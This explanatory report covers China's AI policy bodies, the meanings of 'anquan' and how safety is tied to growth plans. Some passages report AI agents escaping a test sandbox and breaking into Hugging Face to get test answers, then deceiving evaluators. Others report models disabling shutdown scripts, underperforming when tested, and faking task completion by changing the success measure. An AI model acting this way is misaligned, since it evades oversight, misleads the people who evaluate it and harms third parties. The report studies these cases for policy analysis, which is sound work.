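# Chinese AI safety institutions and national growth priorities

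## Who makes AI policy in China

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence in the world, and China's government wants that technology to raise growth without endangering the public or the state. Its official formula is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The word translated as "security", *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security from threats. At a press conference in July 2026, a spokesman for the state planning agency compared AI to a proverbial fine horse that has to run both fast and steadily, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, an article from the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. The formula doesn't specify how to balance development and security. Officials in several Party and state bodies decide that case by case, and those bodies have different priorities.

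Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, in line with the most severe tier of China's disaster-relief plan. The two main routes it considers are AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that many such bodies now go by other names.

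### The Party and the State Council

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state. Its Central Committee, about two hundred senior officials, meets in plenums, usually once a year, and approves decisions that set the direction for the whole government. Between plenums, the Politburo (some two dozen leaders) and its smaller Standing Committee run the Party under Xi Jinping. Party commissions of top leaders oversee particular fields such as cyberspace or science. The State Council, the cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, issued both of China's major AI development plans. The 2017 plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and AI Plus, issued in August 2025, is a programme to spread AI through nearly every industry.

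Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mapped the bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) and found that almost all of China's AI regulations came from ministry-level bodies. The bodies above them give political direction and approval. The Party still holds the real power, which it exercises through direct reporting lines or the Party committees inside each state organization.

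Policy ideas do not only come from the top, though. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In this case, at least, specialists were working on emergency response before he raised it there. Zhang and colleagues record that the standards committee TC260 released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI in December 2024. The committee issued the final version in September 2025.

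### Agencies for growth and agencies for control

Seven bodies matter most below the top leadership. The table mostly follows Sheehan's account of their roles, and the last column is a rough guide to each body's purpose.

| Body | What it does for AI | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries, leads AI Plus | Growth |
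| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; its institutes set standards, test and certify | Growth, plus technical safety work |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on long-range science strategy, funds major national projects | Growth through research |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Control, above all of content |
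| TC260 | Drafts technical standards under the CAC | Control, in technical detail |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Handles counter-espionage and intelligence, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities | Control, for national security |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Leads AI diplomacy, through its arms control department | China's position abroad |

A company that wants to release a chatbot in China has to deal mainly with the CAC. The agency's officials worked on internet censorship before AI, and their first aim was what they call content security, which means keeping AI output within the state's limits on political and social speech. To enforce those limits, they made model registration and pre-release testing compulsory. The agency also has close access to China's top leaders because it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that Cai Qi, Xi's chief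 of staff, chairs now. Over roughly the past two years, Sheehan reports, the CAC and its subordinates have begun to address other dangers, including psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). By September 2026 the regulator was flagging loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety.

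Much of that wider work goes through TC260. The committee and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, jointly publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. TC260 has also set up a working group just for AI safety. *AI Safety in China* took this as a sign that national safety standards may now come faster.

The NDRC's role is harder to document. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders saw how far behind the United States they were and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, though they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group of several agencies, but he could not confirm it and considers the arrangement's effectiveness an open question. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds some indirect evidence in the July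 2023 rules for generative AI. The NDRC's signature came second, behind the CAC's and ahead of those of five other agencies, and signature order is one of the ways Chinese officials measure influence. The NDRC's rise also brought a new review of how proposed regulations would affect the economy and business sentiment, which gives officials responsible for growth a say over rules written by those responsible for control.

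The difference in interests is clearest in data policy. The CAC used to lead on data policy and focused on regulation. In 2023 the leadership created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to turn data into a source of growth, and gave it some of the CAC's power. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

The balance between the agencies has shifted before. In Singer and Sheehan's chronology, MOST led from 2017 to early 2020, when the state was mostly handing out funding. The CAC led during the crackdown on technology companies that followed, then shared the lead with the NDRC from late 2022. For the period that began in early 2025, they list the key agency as "TBD". MOST moved closer to the Party in a 2023 reorganization and has since housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. It now plays only an indirect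 part in domestic AI rules.

These labels are only approximate. MIIT promotes the industry, but it also co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. At one press conference in August 2026, its vice minister Xin Guobin discussed AI's spread through manufacturing, nearly 200 key AI standards and ethics reviews in several cities, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Even the MSS argues partly in terms of growth. The ministry, which *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) describes as more visible and apparently more influential under Xi, now publishes AI warnings on the social media platform WeChat. In one, it called contaminated training data a danger to "high-quality development" as well as to national security, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety,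 ministry says* (Zou, 2025). Another, covered in MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), was about middlemen who resell access to many models at once.

The agencies often settle their differences by signing the same text. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents that called for both faster development and stronger security. Trivium China described this as a familiar playbook in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). Outsiders can learn from a joint text that the agencies agreed on wording, but much less about which of them gave way.

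### How to weigh a Chinese document

Authority and practical force are separate matters. A Party decision directs every official in the country and contains nothing a company could be fined for breaking, while a technical standard far below it may decide whether a product can launch. By authority alone, the order is roughly this:

1. A decision of the Party's Central Committee. The plenum of July 2024 called on China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and Sheehan add that months then went by without clear signs of a government-connected institution for AI safety. A decision settles the direction and leaves the timing open.

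2. A law, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. The example is the Cybersecurity Law, whose October 2025 revision mentions AI risk monitoring and assessment. AI Safety in China read the new text as a policy signal that creates no binding duties for AI developers. China still has no general AI law. The NDRC said in July 2026 that it would speed one up, and it repeated the promise in November, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported.

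3. A measure from a ministry or the CAC. Most of the duties that bind AI companies are at this level. The CAC and four other agencies issued one on AI companions in April 2026, with effect from July 15, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

4. A technical standard. GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, covers 31 categories of risk. On paper it is only a recommendation. But the generative AI rules require a security assessment before a public service launches, and Zhang and colleagues explain that this standard supplies the concrete criteria. A developer who ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

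5. An essay in a Party journal. Here nearly everything depends on the byline. In January 2022 *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, printed a speech by Xi on the digital economy that listed AI among the fast-moving technologies entering every part of economic life. Officials treat a text like that as guidance. An essay by a researcher in the same journal shows what the editors think it acceptable to argue, which is worth knowing but is not policy.

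6. A scholar's proposal. In March 2024 seven specialists, among them the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, published a complete draft AI law. It has no legal force.

Ministries and provinces hurry to act on State Council plans such as AI Plus, even though these plans are not laws. TC260's risk framework is not binding, but it informs standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, observe that TC260 produced a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework only four months after releasing its first version. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States does.

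It helps to read a policy document's opening lines and signatures, because lower bodies cite the higher ones whose orders they are carrying out. The 2024 guidelines on AI industry standards, available in English in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), begin with the directives of the Party centre. It also helps to check whether a draft is official. zh-ai-community's online index, *China AI Policy*, is presented as a list of official documents, but its forty entries include two scholars' draft laws from the spring of 2024. Foreign commentators can make the same mistake and describe an academic's proposal as China's plan.

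### Advisers, and their unclear line to power

Much of the expertise behind these documents comes from outside the ministries. In a Carnegie Endowment (2023) series, Sheehan traced individual terms in China's early AI regulations back to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. Some ministries own research institutes, such as MIIT's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which publishes reports and tests models. MOST has convened expert committees, and phrases from their ethics principles later appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic statement of 2023. TC260 includes outsiders in the drafting, and its risk framework credits research laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

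The best case for scholars having real influence on AI policy is the 2023 generative AI regulation. Scholars held roundtables on the CAC's strict first draft and published specific amendments, many of which the final text adopted. But Baidu and other companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes, and the leadership was worried about a weak economy. Singer and Sheehan describe all of these pressures, but no public evidence shows how much the scholars contributed to the softening.

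The line between adviser and official is also blurred. One drafter of the March 2024 "scholars'" draft law was a senior engineer at CAICT, MIIT's own institute, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft gives many tasks to "the State" without naming an agency, so it does not show which ministry would gain. CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to the safety institutes, is not formally part of the government, although people told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC.

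The experts' writing also does not show whether they influence policy. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers examined texts by a ministry think tank, a vice minister and two academics. Creemers found that the writers typically study the technology, weigh gains against risks, then recommend how the authorities can guide it in light of existing policy goals. When such a paper matches a later regulation, the expert may have persuaded the ministry, or may have known what the ministry already wanted. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, a late-2025 CAICT report acknowledged loss of control but made it a medium-to-low priority. The report is evidence of thinking close to MIIT, but it does not commit the ministry, let alone the Politburo.

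Sheehan observes that the people best placed to talk with Americans often have little real power in the system, and that those with power often lack the experience or inclination to talk to outsiders.

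## What counts as AI safety in China

Discussing AI safety with Chinese officials poses a translation problem because the word *anquan* appears in the ordinary Chinese terms for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security.

Even the state's own translators render *anquan* in different ways. Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July, and Xinhua published his speech in Chinese and English. In the English version, *Full text*, Xi (2026) asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, and later speaks of "safety and security". Xinhua's Chinese text (2026) uses *anquan* both times. In the later passage, Xi said in Chinese that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight, but in the English version China only "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

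TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is the best official guide to what the word covers, because it puts everything into one catalogue. The table sorts the framework's main concerns by where the harm comes from, but TC260 arranged them differently.

| Concern | What officials fear | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | AI produces or spreads speech that the state forbids | The output itself, whatever anyone intended |
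| Cybersecurity and data security | Hacking, poisoned training data, leaks of secrets and personal information | Attackers, foreign spies, careless staff |
| Social stability | Discrimination, lost jobs, changed attitudes to work, childbearing and education | Wide use of AI, even AI that works as intended |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Lessons in crime, help with weapons | Users with bad intentions |
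| Loss of control | A system gathers resources, copies itself and resists people | The system |

TC260 also counts foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety (*anquan*) risk, because they could cut off China's supplies.

Chinese specialists draw finer distinctions when they need them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of the AI field in China, separates misuse (*lanyong*) from accidents (*wuyong*), according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He wants the law and public opinion to restrain misuse. For accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

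### From two classes of risk to three

In version 1.0, TC260 sorted the risks by origin. Inherent risks come from AI's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. They include reasoning that nobody can explain, invented facts, and back doors in software tools. Application risks come from how AI is used, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive, and ethical risks.

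TC260 put "ideological security" under cyberspace risks, alongside data leaks and automated hacking. It put biological, chemical and nuclear weapons under real-world risks. The cognitive group covered propaganda and "information cocoons", where people see only what already suits them. Loss of control was the last risk listed, at the end of the ethical group, after discrimination and social upheaval. The committee wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

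TC260 proposed only two technical countermeasures for all the ethical risks combined. Developers should filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have emergency controls. Elsewhere, TC260 recommended registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, which could cover frontier models, but it did not specify the threshold.

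Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It added basic principles for trustworthy AI and a class of derivative risks (wider consequences, such as effects on employment and ethics), according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes of risk to version 1.0, but that version, published in 2024, has only two.

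Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 had more than thirty measures, arranged by stage of a system's life. Under these measures, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. Companies deploying it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and those running it should keep logs and watermark its output. The drafters also listed kill switches among the technical measures and began to work out how to grade risks by severity.

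In China's revised loss-of-control scenario, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the new governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a guard against threats to human survival and development.

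TC260 released the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on September 14, 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. The framework keeps the three classes and gives AI agents and robots their own sections. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters.

The change in how TC260 treats loss of control is more significant. TC260 still mentions AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, but dangerous autonomy now also appears near the front of the catalogue, in the same list of model defects as hallucination. Models may take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed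 a test. It describes no tests of its own for these cases. In two years, the committee went from treating these risks as ethical and future concerns to also treating some of them as existing engineering faults.

The drafters go further in the preface, writing that AI progress is already accelerating itself as models learn to improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. Thorbecke (2026) cites this warning in a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, and argues that China and the United States should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

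Officials who presented version 3.0 to the public talked mostly about more basic problems. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division chief at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged an urgent need for regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails.

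### Three cases

A chatbot that gives a frank answer to a question about a forbidden political subject has failed on content security, even if the answer is true and the software worked perfectly. Here *anquan* means the security of the political order. If the user got the answer by slipping malicious instructions past the guardrails, version 3.0 also treats the event as an injection attack, and therefore as a technical weakness of the model. AI developers elsewhere worry about the same trick, which they call a jailbreak, but usually because of other things a model might reveal.

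AI safety in China also covers models that help someone make a pathogen. TC260 describes the risk in terms that would be familiar in London or San Francisco, saying that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, synthesize, acquire and use biological weapons. The 2024 text treats this as a threat to national security, the economy and public health. Here *anquan* means both security against a malicious user and safety if an amateur releases something by accident. TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and tracing what people use AI systems for.

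In April 2026 the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, met Western colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the Royal Society in London. The participants signed a public statement on the spread of AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). They warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

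A company could use the same filter to refuse political questions and questions about pathogens. This makes it easy to conflate the two concerns, but it also gives a regulator that has built a censorship system a starting point for addressing biological risks.

The filter would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's production systems during an OpenAI test. A commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), discussed the case on July 24.

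Zhong's account follows OpenAI's disclosure. The company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers had relaxed the safety limits to see the models' full ability but had barred direct internet access. The agents exploited a vulnerability to get online, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

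Several senses of *anquan* apply at once. Hugging Face suffered a cybersecurity breach, whoever or whatever committed it. OpenAI had a safety accident, because nobody had ordered the attack. Zhong is most interested in loss of control, and explains it through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It ends up using the whole planet to make them, removing whatever is in its way without malice.

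Zhong then argues that an AI's final action may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe. An agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. This is a limit of content security, though the commentary doesn't use the term, because a regulator who inspects outputs one at a time would miss such a route.

The commentary is less convincing when it assigns blame. Zhong writes that strict European regulation hampers innovation and that the break-in proves the American market-led approach neglects safety. One accident at one company isn't enough to prove that. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Straits Times report. Zhong does include doubters, among them Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who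 fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

Interest in the case continued in China. On September 21 a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on it, and Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) reported that the agent had deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. A week earlier, TC260 had described what looks like the same incident in version 3.0, without naming either company. It said that models had broken out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test results.

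### How loss of control entered official language

The promise to keep AI "always under human control" predates ChatGPT. An expert committee convened by MOST included it in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. There it concerned ordinary users' rights to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to halt a system at any time. The norms had no legal force and did not describe a system that resists human control.

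The Central Committee's decision of July 2024, from the Third Plenum, has far more authority but is much less specific. Its single clause on an AI safety supervision system appears in a passage on public security, next to food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. An official could read the clause as an instruction about any of the concerns in the table above. Two months later, TC260 published a non-binding technical document that includes the scenario in which AI tries to seize control. Reuters considers this the first explicit mention of such a scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind.

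Xi told the Politburo study session in April 2025 that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" can mean that operators can control an AI system or that the state can control the industry, and Xi did not say which he meant.

Xi was more specific in his WAIC speech of July 2026. He spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", which are TC260's names for two of its three classes of risk ("secondary" and "derivative" translate the same Chinese word). He repeated the April list of systems to build and added the 2021 aim that AI should always be under human control. He also said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control (*shikong*) must improve. The shared vocabulary suggests that his speechwriters had read TC260's framework. Version 3.0 of the framework, which came out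 after the speech, takes whole phrases from it.

After the speech, no ministry could dismiss loss of control as science fiction. But Xi was addressing a diplomatic audience and set no deadline or threshold. In the same passage, he criticized countries that stretch the concept of national security and put their own security above that of others. Two days later, Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) said that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling development.

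*Shikong* also has a more mundane meaning. In version 1.0, TC260 used it for systems in fields such as transport or energy that fail after improper use or an outside attack. The CAC, NDRC and MIIT listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities in their May 2026 opinions on AI agents. A search for the word in Chinese policy documents will therefore return many texts unrelated to a struggle between humans and machines.

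State security minister Chen Yixin set out a different list of dangers in September 2026, in a magazine that the CAC publishes. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen said hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also said that foreign spies use it to collect data, that Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign products, and that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. Reuters adds that he named two American models when discussing this last danger, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

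China Daily's summary doesn't mention a model escaping its developers' control. Nearly everything in it involves a human adversary, as one would expect from the head of a counter-espionage ministry. Chen asked for a platform to supervise AI security, faster legislation, and more research on chips and basic software. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, a commentary on the article, the lawyer Hengesbaugh argues that China and the United States both have reasons to strengthen governance. Chen's list supports that argument for cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that his ministry worries about runaway AI.

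On November 16, 2026, the print edition of *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even endanger human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet.

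The first of these claims is about the present, but Qing offers no evidence for it, and the others are only possibilities. They come at the end of a paragraph about cross-border dangers, after forged recordings of politicians, AI attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing presents them as more alarming than the rest but gives them only a few lines. The byline gives no office or institution, so the essay doesn't count as policy.

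Most of the essay is about other things. According to World Bank figures Qing cites, a few rich countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. International rules take years to negotiate while the technology changes in months, and countries can't agree on how to audit algorithms or grade risks. Some states, which Qing does not name, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

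Qing wants governments to use AI for monitoring, safety evaluation and emergency response. Qing also wants them to draw red lines that nobody may cross, without saying where, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment so that AI can deliver its full value to the real economy. The essay doesn't propose a pause or a limit on model capabilities. Qing thinks each country should choose its own approach to regulation, and that international cooperation should start with subjects that cause little friction, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leave harder ones for later. That order might seem strange to a reader who takes the sentence about human survival literally. It makes more sense if Qing thinks the danger is real but distant, or that distrust between the great powers rules out anything bolder for now.

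### The charge that safety means political control

A common criticism of China's approach is that "safety" is mostly a polite word for censorship. The rules that bind companies give this criticism a good deal of support. The CAC built its compulsory tests to police speech, and some of TC260's technical language serves the same purpose. AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend. But according to version 3.0, false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and even lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes banned political speech. The concern for ideological security in Chen's article also fits the criticism.

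Much of what TC260 has written since 2024 goes beyond censorship, including a passage about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Some Chinese researchers now say openly that the methods developed for content security fall short. Zhang Jing (2026) reports in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that Ma Xingjun of Fudan University, who works on AI systems that improve themselves, thinks these data-driven methods struggle with agents. In his own experiments, Ma found that an AI would sometimes report a task as finished after changing the measure of success. He considers talk of an AI doomsday exaggerated, so his concern about these technical problems doesn't rest on that forecast.

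Several senior scientists were worried about AI's risks long before the subject was politically convenient. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass humans and improve itself. He was hopeful, but acknowledged that people might meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They traced the danger to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". The paper has very little to do with censorship. Logogram finds it muddled, because it uses "consciousness" sometimes to mean a useful ability to learn and sometimes to mean evading human control.

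Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In January 2026, six months before Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, printed a dialogue with him titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence").

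Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI models' safety should improve at the same pace as their capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. He says developers are far from that line.

Such statements are imperfect evidence of what Chinese experts believe. Logogram points out that these experts seldom contradict the Party in public, and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. They have more freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled. By that reasoning, what Huang wrote in 2015 and 2021 is better evidence of real concern than anything a scientist has said since July 2026, when agreeing with Xi became the safe course. Most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners.

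The laboratories' work is a harder test than their leaders' statements. Huang signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and has since argued for building better defences rather than limiting AI capabilities. But his academy has produced little safety research, according to Logogram. Zhou's laboratory has done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhou presents its SafeWork-R1 model as safe by design, but according to Logogram it seems to have been trained much like any other model.

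Critics have a stronger case when they ask what a company must actually do. The May 2026 opinions on agents come closest to a working rule on loss of control. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The opinions fit that description, since they rely on people being able to notice an agent's mistake and stop it in time.

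## How AI safety is tied to economic growth

Xi Jinping paired development with security years before Chinese officials began to regulate AI. In April 2014 he introduced a "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), which extended the concept of national security from armies and borders to eleven fields, including the economy, culture, technology and the environment. He called development the foundation of security, and security the condition for development. Under this broad definition, nearly every economic decision is also a security decision. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 devoted a whole part to coordinating development and security.

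The current five-year plan, the 15th, makes the pairing of development and security one of six core principles for the entire economy. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, promises to strengthen security as the country develops and to prepare better for worst-case scenarios. Most of what the plan aims to secure, such as harvests, oil reserves, banks and state secrets, has little to do with AI. Political security, which includes the Party's hold on power and its ideology, is the top priority.

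Officials writing about AI use the full formula or a shorter version. The State Council (2025) asked for "security and controllability" in the opening paragraph of AI Plus, at the end of a list that starts with forward-looking planning. Its General Office used the full formula in October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment, which ifeng reprinted.

The Chinese formula calls for pursuing safety and growth together, without ranking them. Suppose a new model would be very useful to manufacturers but does badly on a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would hold it back until it passed under a "safety first" rule, or release it and deal with any harm later under a "growth first" rule. Officials who follow the Chinese formula should look for a way to achieve both goals, perhaps by releasing the model with some functions disabled. If no such way exists, they can't use the formula to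 decide which goal to give up.

Whether Chinese leaders put growth or security first depends partly on which kind of security is at stake. Planners still call economic development the "central task", but leaders have accepted large economic losses for political control. During the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022, they nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry, which Singer and Sheehan cite as an example of ideology taking priority over growth. Singer and Sheehan also see a cycle in AI policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen control to promote growth when they think China is technologically weak and tighten it when they think China is strong.

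### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

According to *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025), the State Council's 2017 plan was for China to reach an internationally advanced level in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also aimed for a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) puts the industry's value at nearly 600 billion yuan (about $84 billion), which would put it ahead of schedule, although what counts as "core" is open to interpretation.

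Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, so the plan can't explain the whole increase. Officials also steered existing government venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions that private investors had neglected.

China's priorities changed after the pandemic. According to Singer and Sheehan, economic growth fell from 8.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. To revive the economy and close the technology gap, China's leaders gave up some control and put off a general AI law.

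In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known start-up with ties to a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Party leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings, and local governments quickly adopted the model. Doctors used it for treatment plans, and officials used it to look for missing people. Private investors were more cautious, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, so state-owned companies and indebted local governments led the expansion. Liaoning, a province in the north-eastern industrial belt, announced plans for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

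DeepSeek's success also brought closer supervision. Provincial officials reportedly screened its would-be investors, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Singer and Sheehan's cycle no longer gave a clear prediction, because technological confidence was rising while the economy was still weak. In July 2025, they described AI Plus as more a rallying cry than a policy.

A month later the State Council turned it into a policy. The council wants AI used in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It didn't specify whether that rate is a share of people, companies or equipment, which gives local officials a lot of freedom in how they report success. On a narrower measure, the share of industrial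 companies that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted in *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026).

Safety is the last of eight clauses on what the AI Plus programme needs, after models, data, computing power, a good environment for applications, open-source software, skilled people, and policy and law. The State Council treats safety as one more input that AI needs to spread. It asks for work on opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

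The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures" to help the country lead in AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

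The Five-Year Plan repeats the AI Plus programme and adds feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters. It also calls for researchers to explore routes to "general AI". Many foreign analysts think Beijing cares mainly about practical applications. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that it is also pursuing artificial general intelligence, and that leaders see frontier research and wide use as supporting each other. His reading of AI Plus is a stretch, since he takes its passages on agents and smart devices to mean a kind of applied general intelligence. The plan's reference to "general AI" is better evidence for his view, though it is only a phrase in a very long list of projects.

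| Document | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
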